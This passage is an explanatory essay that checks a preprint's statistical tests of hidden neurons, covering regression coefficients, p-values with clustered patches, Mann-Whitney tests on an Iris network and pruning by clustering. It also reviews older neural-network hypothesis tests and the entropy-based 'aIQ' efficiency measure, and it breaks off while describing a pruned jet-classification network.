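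The paper's fit statistics imply that the model has 24 fitted parameters, but the table of coefficients has 25 entries, one for each neuron and one for the constant. The paper reports an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 60,332.70 and a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 60,580.15. Both are standard measures that penalise a model for its number of fitted parameters, k. The AIC adds 2k to minus twice the log-likelihood, and the BIC adds k·ln(n), where n is the number of rows. They therefore differ by k·(ln(n) − 2), which is 10.31k for 222,019 rows. The reported values differ by 247.45, so k is 24. The reported residual degrees of freedom, 221,995, also imply 24 parameters. The paper does not explain the mismatch, which is a reason to be careful with the individual coefficients. The code is public, so someone could check.

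The paper is a preprint. AL Mohamad and colleagues posted a single version in September 2024, and there seems to be no journal version or independent replication.

### Which neurons have the largest effect?

The raw coefficients give a misleading order because the neurons have very different scales. Neuron 12 has the second-largest raw coefficient, −1.406, but its activation hardly varies. The paper does not report standardised coefficients, but they follow from its tables. Here are ten of the 24 neurons, in order of their standardised coefficients:

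| Neuron | Raw coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient | Upper quartile | Largest activation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.395 | 4.15 | −1.64 | 5.90 | 202 | < 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.468 | 3.17 | 1.48 | 3.40 | 241 | < 0.001 |
| 22 | 1.776 | 0.83 | 1.47 | 0 | 8.7 | < 0.001 |
| 7 | −0.552 | 2.55 | −1.41 | 4.45 | 190 | < 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 7.5 | < 0.001 |
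| 15 | 1.222 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0 | 3.4 | < 0.001 |
| 12 | −1.406 | 0.030 | −0.04 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.228 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 | 31 | 0.091 |
| 20 | −0.103 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 0.042 |
| 1 | −0.112 | 0.048 | −0.005 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.689 |

Neuron 12 falls from second place to seventeenth, and neuron 4 rises from eleventh place to first. When neuron 4's activation goes up by one standard deviation and the other neurons stay the same, the odds fall by a factor of about five. For neuron 12, they fall by 4%. (A positive coefficient presumably favours cancer. With every neuron at its mean, the log-odds are about −2.2, which is a probability of 0.10, and cancer is the rarer class.)

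Four neurons have the largest standardised coefficients, between 1.4 and 1.7 in absolute value. Neurons 2 and 14 come next, at about half that size. Nine neurons have coefficients of about 0.05 or less.

A few extreme activations may have inflated some of the standard deviations. Neuron 10's activation is 3.4 or less on three quarters of the patches, but its largest is 241, 75 standard deviations above its mean. Neurons 4 and 7 have similar outliers. If the paper's summary statistics cover the 222,019 patches used in the fit, the largest activation alone accounts for about 3% of the variance for neuron 10 and 13% for neuron 6. The paper reports only the largest of each neuron's extreme activations, so there could be many more just below it.

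Outliers hardly affect the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which is another measure of spread. Multiplying the raw coefficients by this distance instead of the standard deviation gives −2.3 for neuron 4, −1.6 for neuron 7 and 1.6 for neuron 10, so these three neurons still have large effects without the outliers. But neuron 22 gets a value of zero, because it is inactive on at least three quarters of the patches, which makes both of its quartiles zero. On the patches where it is active, it adds at least 2.5 to the log-odds on average, enough to multiply the odds by 12. Neither measure of spread works well for every neuron, so an analyst should look at the distribution of a neuron's activations before ranking it.

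Even neuron 12 can matter on rare patches. At its largest activation, 1.06, it lowers the log-odds by 1.5.

### How many signals do the 24 neurons carry?

Each coefficient describes a neuron with the other 23 held fixed, which is hard to interpret if the neurons usually rise and fall together, as the paper's principal component analysis shows they do. This analysis replaces the 24 activations with 24 new variables, called components, without using the labels. Each component is a weighted sum of the activations. The first is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. The second has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

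AL Mohamad and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the first component, another to the first two, and so on up to all 24. Some of their results on the test patches:

| Components | Share of the variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 0.88255 |
| 2 | 80.1% | 0.88824 |
| 3 | 90.6% | 0.88855 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 0.88862 |
| 6 | 96.6% | 0.88860 |
| 13 | 99.6% | 0.88695 |
| 24 | 100% | 0.88614 |

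A model with a single component has an accuracy of 0.8826. It achieves 98% of the improvement that all 24 components achieve over always answering "no cancer". The paper names the six-component model as the best, with an accuracy of 0.8886, although the four-component model classifies about one more patch correctly.

We should expect a single number to be enough, because the network's own log-odds are one weighted sum of these activations. This would be true even if the neurons were unrelated to each other. More interestingly, principal component analysis came close to such a sum without using the labels, so the largest source of variation in this layer must be closely related to the difference between cancer and healthy tissue.

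The components' shares of the variance are better evidence that the neurons overlap. The paper does not mention whether the activations were standardised. If they were not, neurons with large activations dominate the result, and neurons 4, 7, 9, 10 and 14 account for 83% of the total variance. Even then, uncorrelated neurons with the same variances would give the first component only 32% and the first four 74%, compared with the actual 66% and 95%. If the activations were standardised, uncorrelated neurons would give 4% and 17%, so the overlap would be even greater. Either way, about four signals account for nearly all the variation in the layer, and the classification needs only one or two of them.

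Accuracy is slightly lower with all 24 components than with four, by about 140 test patches. This could be chance, especially since the comparison covered 24 models on the same test patches. The components with little variance may also reflect peculiarities of the training patches.

Each component is a weighted sum of all 24 neurons' activations, so this does not show that the network could work with only four neurons.

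### Can the p-values be trusted?

Each coefficient has a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to another. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives a z-value. The p-value is the probability of a z-value at least this far from zero if the true coefficient is zero. The paper's threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05, which the coefficients for neurons 1, 5, 6, 8 and 24 do not meet.

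The rule does not separate important neurons from unimportant ones. Neuron 20 is significant, although an increase of one standard deviation in its activation changes the odds by only 1.5%. The same increase for neuron 6, which is not significant, changes the odds by 4%. With 222,019 rows, even a tiny effect can be significant, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of rows. With one patch in a hundred and the same coefficients, the standard errors would have been about ten times as large, and only neurons 7 and 15 would have been significant.

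Testing 24 neurons also makes false positives more likely. If none of the neurons had any effect, about one would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The Bonferroni correction is a strict remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/24, or about 0.002, neurons 18, 20 and 23 also lose their significance, which leaves 16.

These calculations still assume that the standard errors are correct. The usual formula treats every patch as an independent observation, but the patches come from only 162 women, with about 1,370 patches per woman in the regression. Patches from the same woman share her tissue and her tumour, and probably the staining and scanning of her slides. A hundred more patches from one woman therefore add much less information than one patch from each of a hundred women.

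To see how much this could matter, suppose each woman contributes m patches, and let r be the correlation between two patches of the same woman in the terms (y − p)·h that determine a neuron's coefficient. The variance of the coefficient is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)·r

With m = 1,370 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 14.7, and the standard errors should be 3.8 times as large. Only ten neurons would still be significant. The true correlation is unknown and can differ between neurons. An analyst could avoid guessing it by computing standard errors that allow for clusters, or by repeatedly resampling whole women instead of patches.

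The same problem affects the accuracy figures. The test set contains 20% of the patches, to the nearest patch. A split that kept each woman's patches together would rarely produce this number, so the authors must have split the data by patch rather than by woman. Most women probably have patches in both the training and test sets, and the reported accuracy may be higher than the network would achieve on new patients.

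Another assumption is that the explanatory variables do not depend on the random variation in the labels. Here, training adjusted all the incoming weights so that the 24 activations would predict the labels. A large network can memorise part of its training data, including mistakes in the labels, and the resulting relationship between its activations and those labels will not carry over to new patches. Even a network that had memorised random labels would produce highly significant coefficients on its training data.

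This probably applies to the breast-cancer regression, because its 222,019 rows are exactly the 80% of the patches used for training. Its log-likelihood also indicates that it fits these rows better than new ones. In a maximum-likelihood fit with a constant, the log-likelihood equals minus the sum of the entropies of the predicted probabilities, where the entropy of a probability p is −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). This entropy is at least 1.39 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that the prediction is wrong if the probability is accurate. The log-likelihood is −0.136 per row, so the predicted probabilities imply an error rate of at most 9.8%. The error rate on the test patches was 11.4%.

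Fitting the regression to patches that the network had not trained on would remove this problem. If the standard errors also allowed for clusters, the p-values could be read as tests of whether a neuron in this particular network helps predict the label when the other 23 are already in the model. They would still not show whether the network uses the neuron. That depends on the neuron's outgoing weights, which are known exactly, so no test is needed.

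### Tests of a hidden neuron inside the network

A researcher can treat the whole network as a statistical model, with all its weights estimated from data. An older and more ambitious question is whether the best model of this kind needs a given hidden neuron, or whether that neuron's outgoing weight would be zero with unlimited data.

This test differs from an ordinary test of whether a coefficient is zero. A network with one hidden neuron and one input computes c + b·F(a·x), where a is the incoming weight, b the outgoing weight and F the non-linear function. If b is zero, the output is c whatever the values of x and a, so the data contain no information about a. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentified. The standard theory behind p-values assumes that all estimates settle down to definite values as the data grow, but the estimate of a does not when b is zero, which is the hypothesis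 the researcher wants to test.

*Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks* (Medeiros and Teräsvirta, 2001) describes two further ways in which different weights can give the same network. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their weights doesn't change the output, so a network with h hidden neurons has h! equivalent versions. For sigmoid neurons, reversing the signs of the weights and adjusting the constant also gives the same output. Both are easy to fix with a rule about the order of the neurons and the sign of one weight, but no such rule helps with an irrelevant neuron.

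An irrelevant neuron can also appear useful. Because its incoming weights are free, training can select, from many possible neurons, the one that best fits the noise. The likelihood ratio measures how much better a larger model fits than a smaller one. Fukumizu proved that this ratio can be of a larger order than in ordinary models when the true function needs fewer hidden neurons than the network has. Comparing it with the usual threshold would therefore make superfluous neurons look significant too often.

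Statisticians have looked for ways around this since the late 1980s, when White (1989) reviewed the training of feedforward networks from a statistical perspective in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. One of White's tests, also from 1989, checks whether a linear model has missed a non-linear relationship. In this kind of test, the hidden neurons get random incoming weights (Lee, Xi and Zhang, 2013, *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*). Because those weights are fixed, only the outgoing weights are left to test, and standard methods work.

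Medeiros and Teräsvirta take a different route. They start with a small network and test whether it needs one more sigmoid neuron. If the incoming weights of this neuron are all zero, its activation is constant. For small weights, a polynomial of the third degree in the inputs approximates it well. The researcher therefore does not have to fit the extra neuron at all, and can proceed as follows:

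1. Fit the network with h hidden neurons, and add up the squares of its prediction errors to get SSR₀.
2. Use linear regression to predict these errors from all products of two or three inputs, along with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The sum of squares that remains is SSR₁.
3. Compute T·(SSR₀ − SSR₁)/SSR₀, where T is the number of observations. If the extra neuron is unnecessary, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are products.

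If the test is significant, the researcher adds the neuron and tests the next one. The procedure ends at the first test that is not significant.

The approximation works for networks with a few inputs. Two inputs give seven products, but each of the breast-cancer network's 24 neurons receives 64 inputs, which would give 47,840 products. The approximation also requires a smooth function, and ReLU is not smooth because it has a corner at zero. The theory is delicate even with sigmoid neurons. White and Cho show that, for certain functions, a standard test for an additional hidden neuron needs terms up to the sixth order.

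Anders and Korn were nevertheless optimistic about such tests. Their paper *Model selection in neural networks* (1999) proposed five strategies for choosing a network using hypothesis tests, information criteria and cross-validation. In an earlier version, they called their simulation results promising and recommended statistical analysis as an integral part of neural network modelling. That has not become common practice. *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models* (2023) discusses a test of input variables that White described in 1989, and notes that the test has no known users, perhaps because of unidentified weights.

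*Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) tests input variables without testing individual weights. It measures how strongly the network's output responds to an input by averaging the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input. Equivalent sets of weights give the same output and therefore the same derivative. AL Mohamad and colleagues use this method for input neurons, but use regression and simpler tests for hidden ones.

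A regression on recorded activations avoids the problem of unidentified weights because it treats the incoming weights as fixed, much like a test with random hidden neurons. But the breast-cancer network's weights, unlike random ones, were trained to fit the labels, so the comparison holds only if the regression uses labels that were not used in training.

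## What does a significance test of a neuron's efficiency measure?

AL Mohamad and colleagues tested the ten hidden neurons of their Iris network one at a time, without a regression. They compared each neuron's outputs to the three output units and treated significant differences as a sign that the neuron was efficient. They suggest pruning neurons that do badly on this test. Judging by the published numbers, the test compares outgoing weights, and its result depends heavily on how often a neuron is active. It is therefore a poor measure of how well a neuron separates the three species.

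### The procedure

For each hidden neuron, the test works as follows:

1. Collect the neuron's outputs toward each output unit. In the Iris network this gives three sets of values, one per species.
2. Compare each pair of sets with a Mann-Whitney U test, which makes three tests per neuron and 30 in all.
3. Mark a pair as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

A more general version lets the analyst choose another test, such as a t-test or an analysis of variance.

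The paper has no exact rule for when a neuron counts as efficient. Its alternative hypothesis is that at least two output units differ, so one significant pair should be enough, and all ten neurons have one. But the authors' discussion of the results praises neurons for differing on all three pairs.

### The U statistic and AUROC

The Mann-Whitney test compares every value in one set with every value in the other. A pair counts as 1 if the value from the first set is larger, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise, and U is the total. For the sets {0, 1.2, 2.5} and {0, 0, 0.7}, the zero in the first set equals two values in the second and is smaller than the third, so it adds 1 to U. The other two values in the first set are larger than all three values in the second, so they add 3 each. U is therefore 7 out of a possible 9.

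Dividing U by the number of pairs, n₁·n₂, gives the AUROC, here 7/9 = 0.78. *StAR*, a software tool for comparing classifiers, computes AUROC this way. No regression is necessary, because a logistic regression on one neuron turns the activation into a probability that either keeps the order of the inputs or, if the coefficient is negative, reverses it. Its AUROC is therefore U/(n₁·n₂), or one minus that if the order is reversed.

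If both sets come from the same distribution, U should be close to half its maximum. With 30 values in each set, the expected U is 450 and its standard deviation is about 68, or less if there are many ties. The p-value falls as U moves away from 450, but it also depends on the sample size, as in the breast-cancer regression. An AUROC of about 0.65 is significant at the 0.05 level with 30 values per set, while 0.55 is enough with 300. According to *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, the p-value is always above 0.05 with seven or fewer values in total, however different the groups are.

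### The Iris results

The table below gives U for each pair of output units, with the p-value in brackets if it is above 0.001. The paper numbers the neurons from 0 to 9 here, so neuron 0 is presumably N1 in the table of activations in the first section.

| Neuron | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 2 and 3 | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 (0.044) | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| 1 | 408.5 (0.48) | 719.5 | 719.5 | 2 |
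| 2 | 719.5 | 719.5 | 408.5 (0.48) | 2 |
| 3 | 719.5 | 719.5 | 399.5 (0.39) | 2 |
| 4 | 300 (0.024) | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| 5 | 18 | 277 (0.011) | 882 | 3 |
| 6 | 308 (0.031) | 334 (0.078) | 559 (0.097) | 1 |
| 7 | 738 | 418 (0.60) | 162 | 2 |
| 8 | 481 (0.62) | 772 | 772 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 3 |

A U of 719.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 719.5/900 = 0.80. The authors conclude that neurons 0, 5 and 9 distinguish between the output classes and that neurons 1, 6 and 8 do so less clearly. They don't mention that neuron 4 also differs on all three pairs, or that neurons 2, 3 and 7 fail the test on one pair, as neurons 1 and 8 do.

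### What did the test compare?

Each of the three sets of activations being compared probably contains one value for every test flower, so the same 30 flowers appear in all three. A test set with 20% of the 150 flowers has 30, and the largest U in the table is 900, or 30 × 30. A test of class separation would be expected to compare a neuron's activations for different species, such as setosa and versicolor. The test set has only about ten flowers per species, and the largest possible U for ten values against ten is 100.

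The paper never defines the values in these three sets. A neuron has only one activation per flower, whichever output unit receives it, so the sets can differ only if they include the outgoing weights. Each value is probably the neuron's activation multiplied by its outgoing weight to the output unit that receives it. This fits the paper's interpretation of one high p-value as a sign that the neuron's output weights hardly vary between two classes.

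There is a way to check this. Suppose a neuron is inactive for m of the 30 flowers, and its outgoing weights to two units have opposite signs. One set then contains m zeros and 30 − m positive numbers, and the other contains m zeros and 30 − m negative numbers. A value from the negative set is never larger than one from the positive set. It can only tie, when both are zero, and there are m² such pairs. So

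U = m²/2 or U = 900 − m²/2

depending on which set comes first. Every U in the table with a p-value below 0.001 fits this formula with a whole number m:

| U | m | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 900 | 0 | 9 |
| 18 or 882 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 and 4 |
| 772 | 16 | 8 |
| 162 or 738 | 18 | 7 |
| 719.5 | 19 | 1, 2 and 3 |

This would be a remarkable coincidence if the sets contained anything else. That reading of the sets also explains why the same U so often appears twice in one row of the results. The p-value formula corrects for ties, and with these numbers of zeros it reproduces the published p-values to about three digits. For neuron 6, whose three weights apparently all have the same sign, the p-values fit if the neuron is inactive for 12 flowers.

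The formula implies that neuron 9 is active for every test flower, but the paper's table of activations, which labels this neuron N10, shows it at zero for three of 18 flowers. The test results also imply that neuron 5 is inactive for only six of 30 flowers, but the activation table, which labels it N6, shows it at zero for 11 of the same 18. The activation table and the table of test results probably come from different training runs. The paper's code is public and could settle both questions.

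### Why the result depends on activity

If this reading is correct, the size of two weights has no effect on U when they have opposite signs. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would give the same p-value as weights of 3 and −3, although the neuron with the larger weights changes the log-odds between the two classes 300 times as much.

When two weights have the same sign, the test result depends on both their ratio and the number of flowers, m, for which the neuron is inactive. Even if one weight is far larger than the other, U can differ from 450 by at most (30 − m)²/2. For m = 14 this limit is 128, which gives a p-value of 0.047. For m = 15 it is 112.5, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.077. Any three non-zero weights include two with the same sign, so a neuron that is inactive for at least half the flowers always fails the test for at least one pair of weights.

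Neurons 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 are each inactive for 16 to 19 flowers, and each fails exactly one pair. No outgoing weights would have let them pass all three pairs. A perfect detector of one species, active for its ten flowers and inactive for the other twenty, could not pass all three either.

An analyst can make any neuron fail the test without changing the network's predictions, because adding the same number to all of a neuron's outgoing weights leaves the class probabilities unchanged, as with the two-class network in the second section. If that number is large, the three weights become nearly equal in relative terms, and every U ends up within about 15 of 450. Neuron 9, which has the best result in the table, would then be insignificant for all three pairs.

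### Independence and the number of tests

The Mann-Whitney test compares two separate groups. For two measurements of the same items, the standard alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences within each pair. Dependent observations can produce too many significant results, as with the breast-cancer patches. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* found that the signed-rank test also produces too many when researchers use it to compare models on overlapping training data.

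Here the mistake can have the opposite effect. For each flower, the difference between a neuron's outputs toward two units is its activation times the difference between the two weights. This difference has the same sign for every flower that activates the neuron. If n flowers activate it, the exact p-value of a signed-rank test is 2/2ⁿ. Neuron 1 is active for 11 flowers, so its comparison of units 1 and 2 would have a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.48. All ten neurons would pass all three comparisons.

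That result would be just as uninformative, because it would show only that no neuron has two equal outgoing weights, which anyone can see by looking at the weights.

The Mann-Whitney results also change with a Bonferroni correction for the 30 tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017. Neurons 0, 4 and 5 then each fail the test for one pair, and only neuron 9 passes for all three.

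The paper recommends pruning but doesn't report the obvious check, which would be to delete neurons 1, 6 and 8 from the trained network and measure its accuracy.

### Comparing groups of inputs instead

A Mann-Whitney test can measure how well a neuron separates two classes if the two sets contain the neuron's activations for different inputs, such as ten setosa and ten versicolor flowers. The sets are independent if the flowers are, and U/(n₁·n₂) is the neuron's AUROC for separating the two species.

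Two recent studies of image classifiers use the test in this way. They give each neuron a label, such as "bathtub", and then compare its activations on images of that object with its activations on other images. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), 32 of 64 neurons were active on at least 80% of the images that matched their label. For 29 of these, the activations on matching images also differed significantly from those on other images.

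A significant difference can still be small. Two neurons from *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) illustrate this:

| Label | Active on matching images | Active on other images | Median, matching | Median, other | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 100% | 52% | 4.79 | 0.05 | < 0.00001 |
| Car | 100% | 66% | 1.84 | 0.81 | 0.006 |

Both neurons pass the test, but the "car" neuron is also active on two thirds of the images that don't match its label. Judging from the paper's percentages, the test compared 20 matching images with 1,260 others. With these numbers, the paper's test statistics correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97 for the "bathtub" neuron and 0.67 for the "car" neuron. The AUROC shows the difference between the neurons much more clearly than the significance result, which is the same for both.

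*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models for proteins, uses AUROC directly to measure how well each neuron's activation separates a concept's tokens from other tokens. It assigns each neuron to the concept with the highest AUROC. The highest of many AUROCs will usually be above 0.5 by chance, so the study repeats the calculation with randomly chosen tokens to get a baseline.

Even with the right groups, requiring significance on every pair of classes would be a mistake. Suppose a neuron is active for all setosa flowers and inactive for all others. Its AUROC is 1 for setosa against either versicolor or virginica. For versicolor against virginica, all values are tied at zero and the AUROC is 0.5. The neuron would fail the requirement because of this one pair, even though it identifies setosa without error and other neurons can separate the other two species. In a network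 with many classes, hardly any useful neuron would pass on every pair.

The test can also miss a neuron that is essential in combination with others. In the "exclusive or" network from the first section, h₁ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the regression on h₁ alone gave a coefficient of zero.

### Smaller networks from clusters of neurons

AL Mohamad and colleagues also looked for groups of similar neurons, using hierarchical clustering on their activations. They found three groups: N2, N4, N5 and N8; N1, N3, N6, N7 and N9; and N10 by itself.

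In the paper's description of the method, the next step is to replace each group with a single number, such as the mean of its activations, and train a network on these numbers. The reported experiment instead uses three separate networks, one for each group, with as many hidden neurons as the group has members. The parameter counts show that these neurons receive the four flower measurements directly. For example, the first layer of the four-neuron network has 20 parameters, four weights and a bias for each neuron.

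| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.96 | 83 | 251 |
| Group 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 35 | 107 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 0.97 | 43 | 131 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 11 | 35 |

The paper mistakenly concludes that the first two small networks are more complex than the original, with 29% and 58% more parameters. It compares their totals, 107 and 131, with the original's 83 trainable parameters. The totals include numbers that the training algorithm stores while it adjusts the weights, two for each parameter plus two more. The trained network doesn't need these numbers to classify a flower. Counting only trainable parameters, the small networks have 58% and 48% fewer than the original.

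The accuracies of 1.00 and 0.97 differ by one flower in 30. The paper gives two 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy of the original network, both based on retraining it on random resamples of the data. One runs from 0.87 to 0.97, a range of three flowers. The other runs from 0.959 to 0.964, and the authors describe it as more precise. The second interval is narrow because the calculation divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of retrained networks, apparently 1,000. Training more networks could make it arbitrarily narrow without adding any test flowers. It describes the retrained networks' average accuracy on these test flowers, and is far too narrow to describe accuracy on new flowers. With a test set this small, the results can't rank the four-neuron, five-neuron and original networks.

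The small networks' results suggest that four hidden neurons are enough for this task, but they don't show that N2, N4, N5 and N8 are the four that matter. All the weights in the small networks are trainable, so they could end up far from those of the original neurons. To find out whether the grouping helped, the authors would have to train networks starting from other sets of four neurons, or from random weights, and compare the accuracies.

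The one-neuron network is clearly worse, classifying about 22 of 30 flowers correctly. Even this gap may be partly due to training. A softmax output layer can separate three species using a single activation if low values go with one species, middle values with another and high values with the third.

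## How much of a hidden layer's capacity does a network use?

On the Iris data, a network with four hidden neurons did about as well as one with ten, so the larger network seems to have had unused capacity. Several researchers have tried to measure unused capacity from the activations alone, by recording which neurons of a layer are active for each input, then looking at how many different patterns occur and how often. These measures describe a whole layer or a group of neurons, whereas AL Mohamad and colleagues' significance test is applied to one neuron at a time.

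### The entropy of a layer's states

Schaub and Hotaling (2020), in *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks*, took their idea from research on human intelligence. A study from the early 1990s had found that more intelligent people scored higher at the video game Tetris while their brains used less energy. By analogy, Schaub and Hotaling wanted a measure that favours networks that do their task with few neurons. They calculate the "neural efficiency" of a layer as follows:

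1. For each input, write 1 for every neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for every other neuron. The result, such as 0110, is the state of the layer.
2. Divide the number of times each state occurs by the total number of states recorded, to get its probability p.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the states, E = −Σ p·log₂(p), which is measured in bits.
4. Divide by the number of neurons N. The efficiency is η = E/N.

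The entropy is zero if the layer is always in the same state. N neurons have 2ᴺ possible states, and the entropy reaches its maximum of N bits if all of them are equally common, so the efficiency lies between 0 and 1. (A convolutional layer has one state for each position of its filters on the image.)

| Layer | States | Entropy in bits | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent neurons, each active on half the inputs | 00, 01, 10 and 11, each ¼ | 2 | 1 |
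| Two neurons that are always active together, on half the inputs | 00 and 11, each ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, but on a tenth of the inputs | 00 (0.9) and 11 (0.1) | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| The "exclusive or" network from the first section | 00 (¼), 10 (½) and 11 (¼) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Ten neurons with only three states | each ⅓ | 1.585 | 0.16 |

In the second row, an efficiency of 0.5 seems right, because one neuron could produce the same two states. The last row is harder to interpret. If each of the three states corresponds to one of three equally common classes, the layer separates the classes perfectly. Two neurons would be enough for this, so the low efficiency could mean that eight neurons are unnecessary. But it also means that the layer keeps only the input's class, which is good for the last layer before the output. A high efficiency is ambiguous too, because the layer may have too few neurons,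 as Schaub and Hotaling point out. The "exclusive or" network has an efficiency of 0.75 and needs both of its neurons.

The states include only whether each activation is above zero, not its size. The advantage is that rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the efficiency, though it can change the neuron's raw regression coefficient by any factor. However, a layer whose neurons are active for every input has an efficiency of zero, even if the sizes of their activations separate the classes perfectly.

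The outgoing weights don't affect the efficiency either. Suppose the ten-neuron layer gets an eleventh neuron that is active on a random half of the inputs and has outgoing weights of zero. The entropy rises by one bit to 2.585, and the efficiency rises from 0.16 to 0.24, even though the network's output doesn't change.

### The number of inputs limits the entropy

A fully connected layer can show at most n different states on n inputs. The entropy is highest if every input produces its own state, with a probability of 1/n:

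E = −n·(1/n)·log₂(1/n) = log₂(n)

The entropy measured from 10,000 inputs can't exceed log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. A layer with 128 neurons therefore can't have an efficiency above 13.3/128, or about 0.10, even if its neurons are completely independent. For 1,024 neurons, the limit is 0.013. More data hardly helps, because doubling the number of inputs raises the maximum entropy by only one bit.

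The measured entropy is usually too low even when its upper limit, log₂(n) for a sample of n inputs, is high enough. Ten independent neurons, each active half the time, have a true entropy of 10 bits. A sample of 1,024 inputs could show each of the 1,024 possible states once, but a random sample would miss about 37% of them and repeat others, giving a measured entropy of about 9.2 bits. An analyst should therefore report log₂(n) along with the entropy. If the two are close, the efficiency depends mainly on sample size and layer width.

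### The "artificial intelligence quotient"

To get a single number for a network with L layers, Schaub and Hotaling take the geometric mean of the layers' efficiencies:

η_net = (η₁·η₂·…·η_L)^(1/L)

They combine it with a performance measure P, such as accuracy, in what they call the artificial intelligence quotient, or aIQ:

aIQ = (P^β · η_net)^(1/(β + 1))

A larger β gives more weight to performance. They used β = 2 and multiplied the result by 100.

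They tested the measure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They used two network designs, one with two fully connected hidden layers and the other with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. They tried every combination of layer widths from 2 to 1,024 in powers of two, and trained each combination from eleven random starting points. Including further networks to find the highest aIQ, they trained 2,575 networks of the first design and 26,269 of the second. The table shows the most accurate network of each design and the one with the highest aIQ.

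| Design | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | aIQ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 128, 1,024 | 97.58% | 32.70 | 242,826 |
| Fully connected | 11, 4 | 92.91% | 86.41 | 8,733 |
| Convolutional | 1,024, 1,024, 1,024 | 99.16% | 24.28 | 43,030,538 |
| Convolutional | 3, 9, 4 | 96.84% | 88.28 | 1,392 |

The small convolutional network reaches almost 97% accuracy with only 1,392 parameters, about 31,000 times fewer than the largest network, but it makes nearly four times as many errors as that network.

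The large fully connected network has a low aIQ because it was tested on only 10,000 images. With that many images, the efficiencies of its two layers can be at most 0.104 and 0.013, which have a geometric mean of 0.0367. Combined with an accuracy of 0.9758, this gives an aIQ of 32.69, almost exactly the published 32.70. Nearly every test image must therefore have produced its own state in both layers, and any equally accurate network of this size that did the same would get the same score. Schaub and Hotaling noticed this limit when they found only 60,000 states in large layers on the 60,000 training images. The limit on those images is 15.9 bits, so the same network could appear about a fifth more efficient than on the test images.

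The aIQ also gives accuracy surprisingly little weight. The network with 11 and 4 neurons has an efficiency of 0.75. With this efficiency, a network that recognised only 22% of the digits would have the same aIQ as the large network, which recognises 97.58%.

Experiments with dropout show the problem in real networks. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Schaub and Hotaling expected it to lower the efficiency because it encourages redundancy. In their convolutional networks with at most 16 neurons per layer, it raised the efficiency of 99% of the architectures and improved the accuracy of none. In the network with 3, 4 and 7 neurons, the efficiency rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and the accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.2%, yet the aIQ rose from 83.7 to 85.5. Schaub and Hotaling suspect that dropout adds noise that increases the entropy.

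They also tested batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer during training so that neurons tend to be active closer to half the time. As expected, it raised the efficiency of about 74% of the fully connected architectures with at most 16 neurons per layer, and it raised the accuracy of 78% of these architectures. But it lowered the efficiency of the network with 11 and 4 neurons from 0.75 to 0.63.

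They also claim that networks with a high aIQ resist memorisation. After they replaced 75% of the training labels with random ones, a convolutional network with 2, 8 and 8 neurons still reached 92.5% accuracy on the test images, compared with 44.2% for the one with 1,024 neurons in every layer. However, the networks with a high aIQ are also tiny, and so have little room to memorise 45,000 random labels, whatever their efficiency. On 280,000 digits from another collection, the small convolutional network nearly matched the large one (89.4% and 90.6%), but a small fully connected network did much worse than a large one (58.4% and 76.2%).

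Schaub and Hotaling list several weaknesses of the measure. If one class is more common than the others, its states will be more common too. Equally common states may also be the wrong ideal, because a good layer might use a few states often and many rarely. And recording every state is impractical for large networks.

### Pruned networks of the same design

A fairer test of the link between efficiency and memorisation would keep the network's size fixed. Hawks, Duarte and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Ps and Qs*, a study of networks that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The network receives 16 measurements per jet, has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 neurons, and distinguishes five classes. It has to run in about a microsecond, so the team stored its weights and activations with as few as 4 bits each. For the same reason,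 they repeatedly deleted the smallest weights, about a tenth of the original number at a time, and retrained the network.

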